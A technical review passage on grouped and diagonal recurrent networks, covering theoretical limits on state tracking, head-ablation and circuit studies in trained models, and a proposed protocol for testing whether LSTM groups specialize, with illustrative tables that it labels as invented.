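If dense layers can replace most of what recurrent connections between groups do, grouping should do little harm in networks with such layers. The published figures are consistent with this. Pöppel and colleagues used feed-forward layers between the recurrent ones and found that 12 heads raised perplexity by at most about 2%. By contrast, Gao and colleagues' networks without rearrangement performed 5% worse with two groups and 10% worse with four.

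The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differ in their data, their models and which weights they split. Their percentage changes in perplexity aren't directly comparable either, because one is per word and the other is per token, and a token is often only part of a word. A direct test would train the same model with and without groups, each with and without dense layers between the recurrent ones, and adjust the widths to keep parameter counts equal.

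In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) reduced each group to a single unit. They made the recurrent matrices of an LSTM and a GRU diagonal so that they could process all positions of a sequence in parallel, by repeatedly solving a linear approximation of the recurrence. They acknowledged that this splits the layer into independent one-dimensional networks, and relied on the feed-forward layers to mix features. With about 7 billion parameters, the diagonal LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and the diagonal GRU 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, a linear recurrent model.

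This is good evidence that a large language model can work well without any recurrent connections between units. It doesn't show what those connections would have added, since Danieli and colleagues didn't train a dense LSTM at that size. They chose the diagonal design because doing so is difficult. Their models also include convolutions over time, which provide another way to combine information.

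### What stacking restores

Theorists have studied the same trade-off through state tracking, in which each input is an operation and the network must track the combined result. For example, a program sets $x, y, z$ to 0, 1, 2, then swaps $x$ with $y$, $y$ with $z$, and $x$ with $y$ again. The final value of $x$ is 2. Swapping $x$ with $y$ and then $y$ with $z$ gives a different result from doing those two swaps in the opposite order.

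Many recent linear recurrent models use a recurrent matrix that depends on the input at each step but is always diagonal. Each state entry is therefore multiplied by a series of numbers, whose product is the same in any order. The models also add an input term, whose effect does depend on order. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) proved that even with this term, one diagonal layer at finite precision can track a set of reversible operations over sequences of any length only if the operations give the same result in any order.

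Stacking layers restores part of what was lost. The six ways of rearranging three objects correspond to flips and rotations of a triangle, and two diagonal layers can track them:

1. The lower layer stores a sign, starting at +1, and reverses it at every flip.
2. The upper layer stores one of three positions, starting at 0. A rotation moves it forward if the sign is +1 and backward if the sign is −1.

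A flip followed by a rotation leaves the sign at −1 and moves the position back from 0 to 2. A rotation followed by a flip also leaves the sign at −1, but the position is 1. Each layer only adds up its own changes, but the lower layer's sign determines which change the upper layer makes, so the result still depends on the order. In general, Shakerinava and colleagues proved that $k$ diagonal layers can track a set of operations if and only if it breaks down into $k$ such stages, within each of which order does not matter.

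However, training did not find this solution. Two-layer diagonal models trained on sequences of up to 60 operations failed to reach 90% accuracy on the triangle task at length 100 or more, while a single-layer ordinary recurrent network stayed above 90% at length 1,000. When Shakerinava and colleagues started a diagonal model close to the solution above, it learned the task and worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. Dense connections between layers can therefore make up for missing recurrent connections in principle, but a model may not learn to use them this way in training. The ordinary network is also nonlinear, so the recurrent connections between its units may not be the only reason it succeeded.

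No stack of diagonal layers, however deep, can track the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, because they don't break down into stages in which order doesn't matter. *Yggdrasil* (2026) proves a related result for stacks in which an input may also reset a state entry, provided each layer has finitely many reachable states.

Larger blocks can preserve the order of inputs in cases where more layers can't. *Symmetry in Time* (Shikder, Dey and colleagues, 2026) considers linear networks whose recurrent matrix changes with the input. If the matrices give the same result when multiplied in any order, one change of coordinates can make them all diagonal. Otherwise, it can at most make them block-diagonal, with blocks that evolve independently and are combined only at the output. To preserve order, a block needs transitions with at least four real dimensions, such as 2-by-2 real matrices or quaternions,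 which are four-part numbers that can represent rotations in space. Adding more blocks with fewer dimensions doesn't help.

A single quaternion block can track the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. To track all 120, Shikder and colleagues placed a unit that stores a sign below a quaternion block, for a total memory of five numbers. Their model made no errors on this task with 32 different operations, even on sequences 25 times as long as those in training. The best earlier linear models were near chance, at about 1% accuracy. In this kind of network, the size of a block therefore determines which operations it can follow. The earlier argument that blocks are only a choice of coordinates applies only to recurrent matrices that stay the same at every step.

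Other theory covers recurrent cascades of simple nonlinear units, in which each unit receives its own past state, the input and signals from earlier units, with no loops between units. A stack of one-unit groups has this form. Knorozova and Ronca showed in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) that if the units use tanh or a sign function and have positive recurrent weights, the regular languages these cascades can recognize are exactly the star-free ones. Regular languages are the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize, and the star-free ones are those that don't require counting in cycles, as parity does. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024), by the same authors, showed that when some inputs can occur any number of times without affecting the output, a three-state machine can replace each unit and the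 cascade can't recognize anything beyond the star-free languages.

These results rest on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that every finite-state machine can be built as a cascade of simple components. *Automata Cascades* (2022) restates the theorem for learning theory. Cascades made only of switches that can be set, reset or left alone recognize exactly the star-free languages. Other regular languages require components that can cycle through states, which a unit with a negative recurrent weight can do by changing sign at each step. That may be how the one-unit LSTM and GRU cells of Danieli and colleagues solved parity perfectly with a single recurrent layer, while Mamba2 stayed near chance at 51%.

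These theorems don't cover stacks of LSTM heads, which have gates and recurrent connections among their units. A head with 64 cells is itself a small nonlinear recurrent network, and Shakerinava and colleagues note that such networks face no theoretical barrier on any of their tracking tasks. If one head is large enough to track a whole sequence of operations, the lack of connections between heads doesn't prevent the model from solving the task. If the task needs more memory than one head has, several heads must share the work, and the layers above can combine only what each head has stored on its own.

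## What has been measured inside trained grouped models

The theorems limit what separate heads can compute, but they don't determine what each head does in a trained model. Finding that out requires removing or probing the heads one at a time, and nobody seems to have published such a test for a grouped LSTM.

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg report perplexity, size and speed. Gao and colleagues add translation and summarization scores. In their ablation, they remove the rearrangement between groups, but they don't remove any of the groups. In *FlashRNN*, Pöppel and colleagues compare layers with one head to layers with 12, again by perplexity, size and speed. They test only one specific ability, parity, and use it to compare kinds of layer, not individual heads.

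The ablations in *xLSTM* also change whole components, such as the gating or the type of memory. One result there suggests that sLSTM layers contribute something mLSTM layers don't. Pöppel and colleagues gave small models up to 256 pairs of items to memorize and recall. A model with equal numbers of sLSTM and mLSTM blocks did better than one with only mLSTM blocks, although the mLSTM has the larger memory. It is unknown whether any particular sLSTM heads were responsible. Beck and colleagues later varied the number of heads in 7-billion-parameter models, but they used mLSTM heads and again compared complete models.

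Searches of arXiv for work on sLSTM and xLSTM heads found no study that removes or probes a single head. For block-diagonal GRUs, the search covered only work on DreamerV3, so studies of other models could exist. The nearest evidence comes from three kinds of recurrent network that partly resemble a grouped LSTM.

### Small circuits in DreamerV3

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) looked for the parts of the DreamerV3 agent's network that store and use memories. The method learns a mask that keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. Keeping as little as 0.16% of the parameters was enough to retain full performance on a task. Sobotka also used the parts it found to edit the agent's behavior after training, with an average success rate of 90%.

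The circuits Sobotka describes would be direct evidence about groups if they followed the blocks of a block-diagonal GRU. Some versions of DreamerV3, such as the one described in *TaskSense* (2026), have such a GRU, but Sobotka does not say in the abstract which type of GRU was used or where the circuits lie relative to any blocks.

In a GRU with eight equal blocks, each block has 12.5% of the recurrent weights, 78 times the circuits' 0.16% share. A circuit that small could sit entirely inside one block or have a few weights in each, so its size doesn't show where it is. Counting the surviving recurrent weights in every block would distinguish these cases, since a circuit unrelated to the block structure would have about an eighth of its recurrent weights in each.

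Sobotka reports that the circuits emerge early in training, and that applying them as masks can improve an undertrained agent. If a mask improves an agent, choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training. A circuit that performs a task on its own may therefore differ from the mechanism the complete network used.

Blocks in DreamerV3 are also less separate than their recurrent weights suggest. At each step, the agent infers a second set of state variables from the current image and the GRU's whole hidden state. These variables enter the GRU at the next step, so one block can influence another after a single step. This feedback also occurs during training, whereas a language model's sampled tokens are fed back only during generation.

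### Heads that retrieve answers

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, removed individual heads from trained Mamba models, which use linear recurrence. They compared Mamba models with transformers on retrieval, which means finding a piece of information given earlier in the text.

Bick and colleagues used MMLU as their main benchmark. The model answers its multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D, so guessing scores 25%. They found that two kinds of head together select the letter. A gather head collects the words of each answer option into the position at the end of that option. In a later layer, an aggregate head compares those positions and passes on the information from the best one.

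To isolate these heads, Bick and colleagues deleted the later layers of each model until accuracy was about to collapse. In the last two remaining layers, they kept only the heads they had identified, and then removed one or both kinds:

| MMLU accuracy of the pruned model (%) | Both kinds kept | Gather removed | Aggregate removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
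| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (Mamba-1) | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

In the transformer, removing either head lowers accuracy as much as removing both, as one would expect if each stage is useless without the other. Bick and colleagues describe the recurrent models' accuracy as near random after either kind of head is removed, but it is still 36% to 42%. Falcon-Mamba loses 16.4 points when one kind is removed and 12.9 when the other is, which adds up to slightly more than the 27.3 points it loses when both are removed. Its two stages therefore seem less dependent on each other than the transformer's.

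The damage was still specific, since scores on benchmarks that depend mainly on knowledge changed by less than 0.1 points when either kind of head was removed from the recurrent models. Bick and colleagues also blocked every flow of information through the remaining heads except those that gathering and aggregating require, and MMLU accuracy stayed the same. This is better evidence of what the heads do than removal alone, because it shows that the proposed operation is enough to produce the result.

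Falcon-Mamba provides stronger evidence of specialization in recurrent models than Llamba does. Llamba learned by imitating Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, and its retrieval heads are in the same two layers as Llama's, so it may have copied its specialization from Llama. Falcon-Mamba did not learn by imitating another model. However, its "heads" are single channels, and the experiment kept four of 8,192 in each of the two layers, so they are more like individual units than like the groups of an LSTM.

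In complete models, the recurrent heads looked less specialized. Removing the 30 heads most important for retrieval lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 68.1% to 38.7%, but Llamba-8B's only from 60.7% to 58.1%. Bick and colleagues conclude that the recurrent model spreads retrieval over many weaker, overlapping heads. The smaller Llamba-3B fits this description less well because it lost 10 points after the first 10 removals and little more after the next 20. Removing the 30 heads from Llamba-8B also raised its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 4.1 to 7.4. There are no matching figures for 30 randomly chosen heads, so it's hard to know how much of that rise was specific to retrieval.

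### How those heads differ from LSTM groups

A Mamba head and an LSTM group have one important property in common: neither receives the state of its neighbors in the same layer. They differ in what happens inside. An LSTM group has recurrent weights from its hidden state to its own gates, whereas a Mamba head has gates that depend only on the layer's input. For a single number in a Mamba head's memory, the update and output are

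$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t,$$

where $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ come from the input. Starting from zero and applying the update repeatedly gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} m_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad m_{ts} = c_t\, a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{s+1}\, b_s.$$

The number $m_{ts}$ measures how much of the input at position $s$ reaches the output at position $t$, much as an attention weight does in a transformer. Bick and colleagues could block this flow by setting $m_{ts}$ to zero, without changing the flow between any other positions. The same edit in an LSTM group would change its hidden state at step $t$, and therefore its gates at step $t+1$ and everything it stores afterwards.

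This difference also limits what a Mamba head can specialize in. The head can keep, fade and release items, but its memory can't affect how it treats the next input. An LSTM group's memory can, so the group could learn a small procedure, such as counting open brackets while ignoring everything inside quotation marks. The Mamba results are good evidence that heads without shared state can learn identifiable functions, but they don't show whether only one LSTM group would learn such a procedure or several would learn overlapping versions. An mLSTM's memory also can't affect how it treats the next input. Pöppel and colleagues note that having several heads is equivalent to having several cells in an mLSTM, because its cells don't interact.

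The closest study of a network whose state does control its later updates looks at a convolutional LSTM trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) found that some channels of the hidden state store planned moves. High activity at a location in one of these channels means that a box there will be pushed in the direction assigned to that channel. The weights between the channels encode the resulting change in position, which appears to be how the network extends a plan from one move to the next.

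These channels have clear functions but are connected, and the network uses those connections to plan. If the channels for "up" and "left" had been in different groups, the recurrent weights could not have extended a plan around that turn. *xLSTM* likewise cites earlier work that found single units for grammatical number, syntax and sentiment in ordinary LSTMs. Specialized parts can therefore form inside a densely connected recurrent layer, so finding a function in one group of a grouped LSTM wouldn't show that grouping caused it.

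### A test for one model

A convincing test of specialization needs to compare the groups with other ways of dividing the units. It could start with the example model in the public xLSTM code, which has four sLSTM heads. There are only 15 ways to remove one or more of them, so an experimenter could try them all.

The simplest illustration has two groups and two sub-tasks, say making verbs agree with their subjects and closing quotations. The experimenter chooses the sub-tasks and collects suitable sentences before looking at the groups. Let $D_{g,s}$ be the rise in loss on sub-task $s$ after the removal of group $g$. An index for each group is

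$$I_g = \frac{|D_{g,1} - D_{g,2}|}{D_{g,1} + D_{g,2}}.$$

It is 0 if the group matters equally for both sub-tasks and 1 if it matters for only one. Unlike the index that Béna and Goodman used, it measures damage to the model's own predictions and not the information that a module contains. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Removed (invented data) | Rise in loss, agreement | Rise in loss, quotations | Index |
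|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialized model:** group 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Group 2 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Both groups | 0.38 | 0.35 | |
| **Redundant model:** group 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Group 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Both groups | 0.45 | 0.40 | |

The index is $(0.30-0.05)/(0.30+0.05) = 0.71$ for group 1 of the specialized model and $(0.28-0.06)/(0.28+0.06) = 0.65$ for group 2. Each group also matters most for a different sub-task, which the index alone doesn't show. If group 2's numbers were swapped, its index would still be 0.65, but both groups would matter mostly for agreement. That could happen simply because agreement is easier to disrupt.

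In the redundant model, removing either group alone barely changes the losses, while removing both raises them by 0.45 and 0.40. Evidently, either group can do both jobs. Someone who removed only one group at a time might conclude that the layer was unimportant. The indices of 0.33 are misleading because they come from differences of 0.01, which could easily be noise. In the specialized model, the rises from removing each group separately add up to 0.36 and 0.33, close to the effect of removing both.

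#### Random sets of units

If the layer has 128 units in two groups of 64, the experimenter should also remove random sets of 64 units. *Head Pursuit* (2025), a study of attention heads, similarly compared its selected heads with 10 random sets of the same size and distribution over layers. Ten sets are too few for a firm conclusion here, because a group no different from a random set would still have the highest index of the 11 about 9% of the time. With 99 random sets, that falls to 1%.

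This control guards against crediting a group with an effect that comes mostly from one unit. Suppose that a single unit in group 1 tracks grammatical number. Removing group 1 would damage agreement, but so would removing any random set that contains that unit, and about half of them do. The unit's function would be real, but it would have little to do with how the units were grouped.

Unlike removing a group, removing a random set of units also disturbs the surviving units through their recurrent weights. A fairer method is to run the whole recurrence as usual and hide the chosen units only from later layers. In a strictly grouped layer reading a fixed text, hiding a whole group has exactly the same effect as deleting it, so one method works for every comparison.

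#### A dense model divided afterwards

The next comparison is with an ungrouped model trained on the same data. Its units have no given groups, and there are about $10^{37}$ ways to divide 128 of them into two equal sets. A random division would be too weak a baseline, because related units could be anywhere in the numbering. The experimenter should instead use half of the test sentences to search for a division with high indices, then measure the indices on the other half. If the same sentences were used for both steps, some of the many possible divisions would look specialized by chance.

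If the best division of the dense model has indices near 0.7 on the new sentences, grouping has not increased specialization, although it may have made the parts easier to find. Indices near 0.1 would suggest that grouping has increased specialization. Limited capacity can also make parts specialize, so the dense model should match the grouped model's width in one comparison and its number of parameters in another.

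#### Several training runs

One trained model might divide the work by luck, so the experimenter needs to repeat the training from different starting weights. Groups can swap jobs between runs, so they have to be matched by function before averaging. Suppose that in a second invented run, removing group 1 raises the agreement loss by 0.07 and the quotation loss by 0.27, and removing group 2 raises them by 0.31 and 0.04. Averaging the two runs by group number gives 0.185 and 0.16 for both groups, an index of only 0.07. If the groups are matched by function, the averages for the agreement groups are 0.305 and 0.045, an index of 0.74. The matched quotation groups have an index of 0.62.

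Matching can also make noise look like a consistent result, because in almost any pair of groups one will favor agreement slightly more than the other. As with the dense model, the experimenter should match the groups on half the sentences and calculate the indices on the other half.

### How later layers distort the result

Even with these controls, removing a group measures its effect on the output through every later layer, and dense layers can make an important group look useless. For example, groups A and B might both send a signal of 1 when the subject is plural, to a later unit that adds the two signals but can't exceed 1. The unit still outputs 1 when only one group is removed, so neither removal has any effect. This is one way the redundant pattern in the table could arise.

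Later layers can also make up for damage to earlier ones. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed attention heads that seemed to help two small transformers resolve ambiguous words, and compared the damage with that from removing other heads. Removing the chosen heads did more harm on average across layers. But when the heads were in early layers, the difference had disappeared by the final layers. The larger model, with 410 million parameters, also showed no clear effect at its best-performing layer.

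The opposite error is also possible, because setting a group to zero can make it look responsible for agreement when it carries no information about the subject. Suppose group A always sends 1, whatever the text, while group B sends 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. A later unit adds the signals, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. Its output is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, so all its information about the subject comes from B. Setting A to zero makes the output 0 in both cases, and agreement fails.

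Replacing A's output with its average, 1, avoids this mistake. It also reduces distortion from normalization across the whole vector, which can rescale one group's output when the experimenter sets the other's to zero. Using the average can still cause problems, because later layers may never have received that value together with the other group's current output.

A transplant would test the function more directly. The experimenter copies group 1's hidden and cell states from a sentence with a plural subject into the same point in a sentence with a singular subject. If group 1 stores grammatical number in a form the rest of the model uses, the model should now give a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one. Its predictions of quotation marks should not change. As a control, the experimenter can transplant group 2's states instead, or group 1's states from another sentence with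 a singular subject.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) shows that a component can pass the earlier tests and still fail this one. The transformer heads it examined were necessary for their tasks and often contained readable information about them, and restoring their activity on the same prompt repaired the damage. But moving that activity to a different prompt had no effect, pushed the answer in the wrong direction or did no better than the controls. Such transplants are convenient to test in a strictly grouped LSTM layer, because the transplanted group continues from its new state without affecting the other groups in that layer.
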